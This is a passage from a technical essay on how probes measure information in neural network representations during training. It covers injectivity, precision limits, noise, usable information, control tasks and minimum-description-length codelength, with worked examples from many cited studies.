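Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and program code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. No pair was closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced about 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again none collided.

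In another experiment, closer to the question of erasure, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, so predicting it doesn't require the passage. The last-token vectors still differed from passage to passage, and in Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance between them grew from 0.046 in the first layer to 6.227 in the last.

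Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the search on models whose weights they had rounded to 8 or 4 bits. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew. At 4 bits they were 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as before rounding. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network that still computes its activations at higher precision. The distances are also not adjusted for vector length, so part of their growth may come from longer vectors.

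Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves. The margin m is the smallest distance between the activation vectors of any two prompts in a set. No two vectors can become identical if each moves by less than m/2, but larger moves could bring the closest pair together at their midpoint. Rounding each of d entries to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a vector by at most √d·δ/2, so all the vectors stay distinct if δ is below m/√d. For vectors of 4,096 entries and a margin of 0.62, the step must be below about 0.0097. This is a worst-case bound, so coarser rounding may still keep all the vectors distinct.

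In the experiments, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions in any of the Llama and Qwen models. With 4-bit rounding, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss used one step size per layer, set by the largest entry in any vector. A few very large entries can make that step so large that most other entries round to zero, so a better rounding scheme might avoid many of these collisions.

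Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked its margins. The measure was the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, which limits the influence of outliers, divided by the average length of the vectors. It stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04 throughout training, so training did not push whole prompts together in this model. Information about a single property could still have faded, because other differences between two prompts can keep them far apart.

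### The same information at every checkpoint

If the map from text to vectors is injective at every checkpoint, then I(T;R) always equals I(T;S), where S is the text up to the position under study. Mutual information therefore stays constant throughout training, at the value it had in the untrained network. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is correct in exact arithmetic, and it would settle the question in favor of re-encoding for any decoder-only model that meets the assumptions.

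But the theorem applies equally to a network with random weights on which a probe fails. It can't be used to tell a checkpoint that represents parts of speech along clean directions from one that scatters them in a pattern no practical decoder could learn. Training changes much that mutual information does not measure, and the theorem does not cover those changes.

Badger (2026) makes a related objection in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. A model is almost guaranteed to give distinct vectors to any finite set of texts, so Badger calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 96 hours on an older type of graphics processor. Badger froze small transformers and trained a second network to reconstruct a 512-token text from the last token's final vector. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right when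 the frozen model had learned to predict the next token, 4.7% when the model was untrained, and 33.5% when the model had learned to reproduce its own input. The low scores do not prove that information is missing, since a better decoder might do better, but they show that injectivity does not guarantee that the text can be recovered in practice.

Mutual information becomes a more useful measure of what training does where the theorem's conditions fail.

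### Where a network can really lose information

Computers store each activation with limited precision, and this alone can merge prompts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the vectors for some pairs of prompts get ever closer as the prompts grow longer. One such pair is a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance. Attention then works much like an average, and one more copy of a token barely changes an average over thousands of tokens.

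A simplified case shows when rounding erases information. Suppose a head averages n numbers, all of them 1 except for a single 0. The average is 1 − 1/n. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the largest number below 1 is 1 − 1/256. Once n exceeds 512, 1 − 1/n is closer to 1 than to that number, so it rounds to 1, and the stored average is the same as if all n numbers were 1.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by comparing a string of ones with the same string plus an extra one. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two last-layer vectors was near the limit of machine precision. With varied digits the vectors converged more slowly, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. This is consistent with the collision tests of Nikolaou and colleagues, who sampled ordinary text and code, where prompts differ in many places. Two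 vectors can also differ in exact arithmetic, as the theorem requires, and still be too close for the computer to separate.

Training may counteract some of this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes how transformers tend to mix tokens too much as they get deeper and process longer texts. It links this tendency to the large share of attention that many heads give the first token, which leaves less weight for averaging over the others.

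Noise also destroys information. Dropout does this during training by setting random activations to zero, but researchers normally switch it off before they collect representations. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added noise to stored activations so that the original text would be harder to recover from them. A trained decoder reconstructed 94% of the texts exactly from clean GPT-2 states, but none after Bell added Gaussian noise, with more of it in the entries that matter least to the model's predictions.

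Many image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a single unit outputs max(0, wx), the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 both give zero for every negative weight w. Negative weights make up half of the real line, so the set of weights where the inputs collide does not have measure zero, and the argument fails. A residual connection can restore it. If the layer outputs x + v·max(0, wx), the two inputs collide only when w is positive and vw = −1, which is a curve of measure zero in the plane of possible weights. Von Strauss leaves ReLU networks outside the formal result but expects a similar picture for transformers that use ReLU. Neither the result nor that expectation covers an ordinary ReLU image classifier without residual connections.

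Pooling, which image networks use to summarise neighbouring positions, can also merge inputs. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in a group, so (3, 1) and (3, 2) both become 3. Averaging turns both (1, 3) and (2, 2) into 2 and removes the order of the numbers. A network that averages its features over a whole photograph loses the location of an object unless the features encode it.

It is harder to judge whether a layer erases information when it has far fewer entries than the layer below. Such a layer maps many points of the continuous space below it to the same point, but there are only finitely many prompts, and in exact arithmetic they will usually land on different points. Precision therefore limits how many prompts the layer can distinguish. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes that a transformer treats all points within a cube of side ε alike.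 Under that assumption, a transformer can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) cases using m vectors of d entries, with each entry between −r and r. For one vector with two entries between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, that is 21² = 441 cases, or about 8.8 bits. A layer of this size could perfectly preserve a property with eight values, but it could not keep a thousand prompts distinct from one another.

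In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector can hold at most 65,536 bits (4,096 entries of 16 bits each). The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector at the last token. Nearly all of these possible prompts are random strings that nobody would type, so the count is not evidence that this happens with ordinary text. The vectors at all positions together can hold far more information. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) calculates the size of what a transformer caches for later tokens as layers × tokens × 2d × bits per entry, where d is the vector width. With 32 layers of this width, that is about 4.2 million bits per token.

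A collision reduces mutual information about a property only if the merged inputs differ in that property. Two prompts that differ only by a trailing line break could merge without losing information about part of speech or topic. Counting collisions therefore can't replace measuring the information about the property itself.

### Erasure at a given resolution

In exact arithmetic, a difference can shrink without limit and still count as fully preserved. For real networks, it makes more sense to ask whether a property survives noise of a stated size.

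Suppose two classes are equally common, and each has a single point as its representation, at a distance δ from the other. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best decoder assigns each noisy vector to the nearer point. It makes a mistake only when the noise along the line between the points exceeds half the distance, so its accuracy is

Φ(δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Noise in all other directions makes no difference.

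| Distance between the classes | Best possible accuracy | Mutual information after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 97.7% | 0.91 bits |
| 2σ | 84.1% | 0.49 bits |
| σ | 69.1% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.2σ | 54.0% | 0.007 bits |

Without noise, every row would show 100% and 1 bit. If training shrinks the distance from 4σ to 0.2σ, the exact mutual information does not change, but with the noise, no decoder can do much better than guessing. This is erasure at a given resolution, meaning that the property is lost once noise or rounding of the stated size is added. A stronger probe cannot help, because the formula already describes the best possible one.

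A claim of erasure has to state its resolution, the noise level σ, because the same property can be erased at one noise level and intact at another. Activations can shrink during training, as they did in Reblitz-Richardson's fragility measurements, so a fair comparison between checkpoints sets σ as a fraction of the typical activation size at each checkpoint. Estimates that sort activations into bins also depend on a resolution, which matters in the dispute over whether networks go through a compression phase.

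How much information can be recovered also depends on the shape of the noise. Bell tested noise concentrated in a limited set of directions in Mistral-7B. An attacker who searched for the stored prompt nearest to the noisy vector found the right prompt 7% of the time, while one who knew which directions were noisy and gave them less weight found it every time. A property counts as erased only if the best decoder for that noise fails, and a simple decoder can make the loss look far worse than it is.

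Rounding differs from noise in that a difference smaller than the rounding step can survive if it is spread over many entries. Suppose two vectors differ by 0.001 in each of 4,096 entries, and a computer rounds them to two decimals. If the entries are spread evenly between rounding points, about 410 of them, or one in ten, will round to different values, and the vectors will remain distinct. If the vectors differed by 0.001 in only one entry, rounding would usually erase the difference.

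The natural resolution for deciding whether the network itself still has the information is that of the number format it runs in. The test with later layers already accounts for this, because the computer rounds the states of layer 10 before layer 11 uses them. If rounding erased a property from every position of layer 10, no later layer could recover it, so a property that a probe can read at layer 20 must have survived the rounding, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold.

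## What can a stronger probe show?

A property can survive every rounding step in a network and still be undetectable by a linear probe, because no weighted sum of the vector's entries matches it. When a refitted linear probe loses accuracy, researchers often repeat the measurement with a small neural network as the probe. If the stronger probe succeeds, the information is there, but a second failure doesn't settle whether it is. A measure of information that accounts for the probe's limits shows why.

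### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information for an observer with limited computational power. The definition starts with a set of prediction rules, V, called the predictive family. Each rule f takes a representation R and returns a probability for every possible value of the property T. V might contain all linear probes, or all networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. The observer must pick a rule from V.

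For this observer, the uncertainty about T that remains after seeing R is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can reach:

H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T|R)]

An observer who never sees R can only give the same probabilities every time, and H_V(T) is the lowest average surprise under that handicap. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

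Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore R. If a rule in V can output certain probabilities for some value of R, V must also contain a rule that outputs those probabilities for every value of R. Linear probes meet this requirement because setting all the weights to zero leaves only the constant term. The requirement guarantees that usable information is never negative.

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the variance in T that a linear regression explains, so R² is usable information rescaled. For the classifiers that researchers use as probes, enlarging the family cannot hurt, because the best rule in a larger family U that contains V does at least as well as the best rule in V.

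Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with ordinary computing power, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information but makes the plans readable, so the usable information rises. Encrypting it again lowers the usable information without destroying any of the message's content. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it explains why learned features are useful. A network's features cannot contain more information about a photograph's label than the pixels do, yet a linear classifier works far better on the features.

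Training can raise or lower usable information. In the two-bit example, the switch to (a XOR b, b) lowered the usable information about a for logistic regression but not for probes with a hidden layer.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the richness of the family, so richer families need more data for the same guarantee. For a linear regression in which the vectors, labels and weights all have length at most 1, a million examples keep the error below about 0.05 bits with 90% probability, however many entries the vectors have.

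### What success and failure prove

A researcher measures neither the mutual information nor the usable information directly, but the number of bits that one fitted probe extracts on new examples. The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

H(T) − cross-entropy of the fitted probe ≤ I_V(R→T) ≤ I(T;R)

A trained probe can do worse than an ideal observer for two reasons. It may be poorly fitted, because of too few examples, a bad regularisation penalty or an optimiser that stopped early. Even the best probe in its family may also fall short of the ideal observer. Together, these two gaps make up the excess that Pimentel and colleagues derived for a probe's cross-entropy.

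The information a probe extracts on new inputs is a lower bound on what the representation carries. If a probe extracts 0.1 bits, the representation carries at least 0.1 bits but could carry 3. A probe can therefore prove that information is present, but not that it is absent. Trying twenty more probes does not change this, because each one gives another lower bound and only the highest matters.

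Even if a stronger probe recovers as much information as the linear probe once did, some may have been erased. The eight equally common word classes from the earlier example have 3 bits of entropy. Suppose a linear probe extracts 2.5 bits at an early checkpoint and 1.2 at a later one, where a nonlinear probe extracts 2.6. The later representation then carries at least 2.6 bits, but the early one may have carried all 3, so up to 0.4 bits could have been lost. To rule out a sizeable loss, the later probe has to extract close to the full entropy.

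Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from a probe's failure than this allows. They converted a language model with 752 million parameters so that every weight in its linear layers takes one of three values, and trained it in this form on 72.4 million tokens. They fitted linear probes to the last layer to pick the right answer to four-option exam questions. Probe accuracy was 43.8% for the original model and 26.2% for the converted one, where chance is 25%. They conclude that the specialist knowledge is substantially absent from the representation. It may be, but a linear probe fitted to 8,000 examples only gives a lower bound on how much knowledge is there, and here that bound is roughly zero.

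*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes cases in which several decoders failed on activations that the model could still use. The study adds function vectors, which are activation patterns that make a model carry out a task, to six language models on 12 tasks. In ten of the 72 combinations, the model gave the right answer with the added vector, but the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations, failed to decode it. A probe with 1,024 hidden units could decode the answer in five of the ten. In the other five, every decoder failed, while the steered model answered correctly 46% to 90% of the time. A function vector is the same for every input, so the information specific to each input must have come from the activations. The probe was also tested on inputs absent from its training set, and it may have lacked information stored in the weights of the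 model's upper layers.

### Control tasks and the dispute over probe size

Strong probes have a different problem: with enough capacity and data, they can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves the input, so their success reveals little about how the network has organised the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, drawing tags in proportion to how common they are. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

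Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe used its extra capacity mostly to memorise, and they recommend probes that are both accurate and selective. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but a much smaller hidden layer did.

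They also found a case where accuracy fell while selectivity rose. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags dropped from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Its accuracy on random tags must therefore have dropped by 6 points. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, and part of the probe's accuracy on the first layer may have come from memorised words. The same could happen between two checkpoints, so it is worth running the control task at both.

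Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for selective probes. They argue that to measure how much information a representation carries, one should use the most accurate probe available, however large, because it gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, since the probe's only input is the representation. They also object to the control task because its best solution is a lookup table of the training labels, and because it removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. They consider memorising words part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

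Their alternative keeps the labels but uses a control function to replace each vector with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word regardless of context. The researcher then reports how much more information a probe extracts from the original vectors. For grammatical relations between English words, the remaining uncertainty was 0.45 bits with BERT and 1.00 bits with fastText's fixed vectors, so context added about 0.55 bits of information.

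Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by arguing that a low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a small error in the probe. They also derive that the two camps' criteria, if both use cross-entropy, have nearly the same error when the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments give this little support, since the rank correlation between the two criteria across more than 10,000 probe settings was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call the criteria highly consistent because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as well, but those correlations are also weak.

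Much of the dispute goes away once the question is specified. Whether a later checkpoint still contains a property is a question about mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues are right to use the best-performing probe to answer it. The probe can memorise labels without undermining this test, because memorised labels help on new sentences only if the representation still identifies the word. Testing whether the network keeps the property in a convenient format requires measuring how much information a simple family of probes can use, which a large probe would obscure.

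Selectivity can also mislead on its own. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses a learned prompt scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, but another test in the same study gave a conflicting result. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. A representation that identifies each word already supplies most of what the control task requires.

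Control tasks are still common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents selectivity as a baseline check on probes. Researchers now also tailor the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into a run without such reasoning. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control tests for this by shuffling the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

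Some probes fall between linear ones and large networks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes using only probe families that can compute the same set of functions after an affine map is applied to the representation. Polynomials of a fixed degree meet this condition because, for example, a quadratic function of an affine expression is still quadratic. A quadratic probe solves the two-bit example, since a = b + c − 2bc, but for vectors of 4,096 entries it needs weights for about 8.4 million products. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead uses codelength, which is longer when the probe is harder to learn.

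### Linear and nonlinear probes over training

If a linear probe's accuracy falls during training while a nonlinear probe's stays level, the network has probably moved the property into a nonlinear format. When both fall, the result is harder to interpret. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found a case where both fell, in a game small enough to enumerate every board. Each board has four records, and each record puts one of six masses into one of five slots. The masses in each slot are added up, and the sum can take 36 values. A small recurrent network encodes the records as a vector of 16 numbers, combines it with a memory of earlier boards, and predicts the category of the next board. Only the sum in slot 1 matters for the prediction.

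Tsiokos trained three networks for 20,000 updates and fitted probes to the 16 numbers before and after training, using 2,048 boards to fit the probes and 512 others to test them.

| Sum to read | Probe | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 (needed) | Linear | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Slots 2 to 5 (not needed) | Linear | 24–37% | 5–10% |
| Slots 2 to 5 (not needed) | One hidden layer, 64 units | about 60% | 38% |

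Before training, the nonlinear probe read the unneeded sums correctly about twice as often as the linear probe, so the random initial network already held them in a partly nonlinear form. Both probes did worse after training. The linear probe's figures exaggerate the fall because it gives rare sums as much weight as common ones. This weighting can make it less accurate than always guessing the most common sum, as it was here, at 5–10%.

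The nonlinear probe's 38% accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If records fell into the five slots evenly and independently, a given slot would be empty on (4/5)⁴, or 41%, of boards, so a probe that always answered zero would be right that often. The true baseline will differ because the game draws its boards differently, but the stronger probe may be doing little better than guessing.

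Tsiokos interprets the declines as reduced readability, not removal of information, and the probe results don't support a stronger claim. In a second version of the game, where the prediction could depend on any slot, linear probes read all five sums from a vector of the same size on 88–95% of boards, so a lack of space in the vector does not explain the declines.

Studies of forgetting in image networks have found smaller differences between the two kinds of probe. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) concerns machine unlearning, in which researchers try to make a trained model forget part of its data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, replacing the linear probe with one that has 128 hidden units raised the recovery score from 83.3% to 86.7% for retrained models and from 90.2% to 93.5% for fine-tuned ones. For another method, it lowered the score from 88.1% to 87.1%.

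*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tests a stronger map between representations rather than a stronger probe. In networks that learn one task after another, it fits a map from the later representations of the first task's data back to the original ones. A three-layer nonlinear map recovered no more than a linear map, and usually slightly less. The study concludes that the recoverable part of the drift is largely linear, but notes that a more expressive map might recover more.

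### Linear and nonlinear probes across layers

Many studies compare linear and nonlinear probes across the layers of a finished model rather than across training checkpoints. These comparisons show whether networks encode properties nonlinearly, but not whether training changes a property's encoding from linear to nonlinear.

Li and Subramani's linear probes for the lexeme scored between 80% and 100% in the first layers and declined towards the last. The steepest fall in English was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 90% to 30%. The nonlinear probes scored higher overall and declined less, and Li and Subramani conclude that the encoding of the lexeme becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. For inflection, both kinds of probe stayed close to or above 90% at most layers.

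Another analysis in the same paper, covering six languages, conflicts with this account. The linear probes beat the nonlinear ones on lexemes by 20 to 50 points, with the largest gaps in the early layers. The size of the nonlinear probe may explain this. It passes each vector through 64 hidden units before classifying it as one of thousands of lexemes (7,848 in the English data), while the linear probe can use all of the vector's entries. The nonlinear family therefore does not contain the linear one and may extract less information.

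Selectivity doesn't help here. Li and Subramani report selectivity near zero for lexemes and 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, and they take the lexeme result as a sign of memorisation. But a word's form almost determines its lexeme, so a control task that assigns an arbitrary label to each word is nearly the same as the real task.

In one study of audio models, nonlinear probes had little or no advantage over linear ones. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, probed four models for speaking style, such as whispering or laughing. At 19 layers, they compared a linear probe with a nonlinear probe that had 256 hidden units. The nonlinear probe scored 1.0 point lower on average, ranging from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The researchers infer that the linear probes decode nearly as much as any probe could.

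Koduru and colleagues' results for one of their own models, Chroma-4B, give a reason for doubt. At the entry to the model's language backbone, the linear probe identified the style of 57% of clips and the nonlinear probe 56%, where chance is 14%. Twelve layers later, they identified 80% and 79%. Unless the extra style information reached the later layer by another route, it must have been present in the states at the entry layer, where both probes missed it. Koduru and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over time before probing, which may have removed patterns over time that the next twelve layers could still use.

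A third kind of comparison varies reasoning effort while holding training and depth fixed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. Their probes used the activations just before the model began its answer to predict how well it would do on a mathematics problem. One set predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right, and another predicted the share of right answers on a different set of problems.

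| Reasoning effort | Right or wrong (AUROC): linear | Nonlinear | Share right (rank correlation): linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

On the first task, the nonlinear probe recovered most of what the linear probe had lost at high effort, which suggests that the signal had become less linear. It recovered nothing at medium effort. On the second task, it did worse than the linear probe throughout. A well-fitted nonlinear probe should roughly match a linear one, so the 0.11 probably reflects a poor fit more than a lack of signal.

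The labels also change with effort. The model solved 86.6% of the first set of problems at low effort and 92.0% at high effort, which left fewer failures for a probe to learn from. Part of the decline may come from this change in the labels rather than from the activations. Labels for how hard human students find a problem stay fixed, and probes trained on them performed about the same at both levels, with a linear correlation of 0.84 at low effort and 0.83 at high effort.

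### A different label for the same board

A gap between linear and nonlinear probes can also arise because the researcher is probing for a poorly suited variable. The best-known case comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it the board. They trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on about 20% of squares, and probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

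*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same kind of model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

The two-bit example explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and let p be 1 if black is about to move. The disc is black when m and p are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is an XOR of the two. If a model stores m and p along separate directions, both are easy to read with a linear probe, but colour is hard. Colour becomes easy to read with separate probes for black's turns and white's turns, because p is constant within each group and colour then depends only on m.

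These results concern finished models, but the same effect could make a probe's accuracy fall during training. If a network switched from tracking colour to tracking ownership, a linear probe for colour would lose accuracy, a nonlinear probe for colour would stay accurate, and a linear probe for ownership would improve. So when a linear probe loses accuracy and a nonlinear one doesn't, there is good reason to look for another variable that linear probes predict better as training goes on.

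### Attributes that survive deliberate removal

Researchers sometimes lower a probe's accuracy on purpose to remove an attribute from a representation. Stronger or newly trained probes have repeatedly detected the attribute afterward.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case in networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. The study subtracts from each vector whatever a linear regression can predict from the chemical composition, then tries to read the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Linear probes could not recover it (R² of about −0.003), but gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, reached an R² of 0.68 to 0.95 on the same vectors.

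For example, suppose a property t takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and one entry of the vector stores 2 to the power t, which is 2, 4, 8 or 16. The best straight line through these values is 4.6t − 4. Subtracting it leaves 1.4, −1.2, −1.8 and 1.6. These remainders have no linear relation to t, so even the best-fitting linear probe explains none of the variance in t. But all four differ, so a lookup table recovers t every time.

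The study calls the trees' success inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work. That is reasonable for measuring linear content. But if the aim is to find out whether the composition can still be recovered from the vectors, the linear probe is misleading, because it missed information that the trees recovered.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to encode tweets for tasks such as judging sentiment. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict an attribute of the tweet's writer, such as race, gender or age, from the encoding, and trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, which predicted the attribute with accuracy well above chance.

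The adversary was trained while the encoder kept changing, whereas the fresh classifier was trained on a fixed encoder. Training also favored any encoding from which this particular adversary could not predict the attribute, whether or not the attribute was still present. A probe's failure is therefore especially weak evidence of erasure when the training objective rewards that failure.

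## Does the cost of learning the probe separate the two readings?

A probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how hard the property was to learn. If a network re-encodes a property in a more complicated format, a probe may need more examples or more hidden units to reach its old accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, combines accuracy and effort in one number, the codelength. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

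### Two ways to send the labels

Voita and Titov imagine a sender, Alice, who has n representations r₁, …, rₙ and their labels t₁, …, tₙ. She must send the labels to Bob, who has only the representations. With K possible labels and no probe, each label requires log₂ K bits. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, they can use its predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives probability p then requires −log₂ p bits, so confident right predictions require very few bits and confident wrong ones require many. The total number of bits is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the whole dataset.

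Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so Alice must convey that too. Sending the weights as they are would be wasteful. Voita and Titov's default probe has about 2 million weights, which take 66 million bits at 32 bits each, while sending all their part-of-speech labels without a probe takes about 5.2 million bits.

The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces a distribution β that is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the others. The codelength is

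L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ|rᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(β‖α) measures how far β is from the prior α and gives the code length of the probe. The other term is the average code length of the labels when the probe's weights θ are drawn from β.

The online code sends no weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's starting weights and training procedure, and split the data into S blocks that end at examples n₁ < n₂ < … < n_S = n. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the last block:

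L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(t_{nᵢ+1}, …, t_{nᵢ₊₁} | r_{nᵢ+1}, …, r_{nᵢ₊₁})

Here θᵢ are the weights after training on the first nᵢ examples. The codelength is the area under a curve of loss against the number of training examples, so a probe that learns from few examples has a shorter codelength. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time series model, saves computation by continually updating a single probe and replaying older examples.

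Any code must use at least H(T|R) bits per label on average, so codelength, like a probe's score, gives only a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the labels.

### Similar accuracy at a different price

Voita and Titov tested the codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which gives each word a random tag. In the table, the number before each slash is for the real tags, and the number after it is for the random tags.

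| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are within 6 points of each other, but the random tags take about half a bit per word to send, more than five times the roughly 0.09 bits for the real tags. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but both codes still need more bits to send them.

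The variational code also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags at layer 1, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Codelength was also less sensitive to the choice of probe. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter codelength.

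Codelength can therefore reveal a change of format that barely affects accuracy, but this doesn't mean it can identify why a probe curve is falling.

### A thousand labels, sent four ways

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 binary labels, with both values equally common. Alice sends the first 100 at 1 bit each, then blocks of 100, 200 and 600 with a retrained probe. Four different representations might produce these results:

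| What the representation offers | Loss per label in the three blocks (bits) | Online codelength (bits) | 1,000 × final loss (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy format | 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Harder format, same end point | 0.8, 0.4, 0.05 | 290 | 50 | 240 |
| Partial loss | 0.211, 0.211, 0.211 | 290 | 211 | 79 |
| Nothing readable | 1, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

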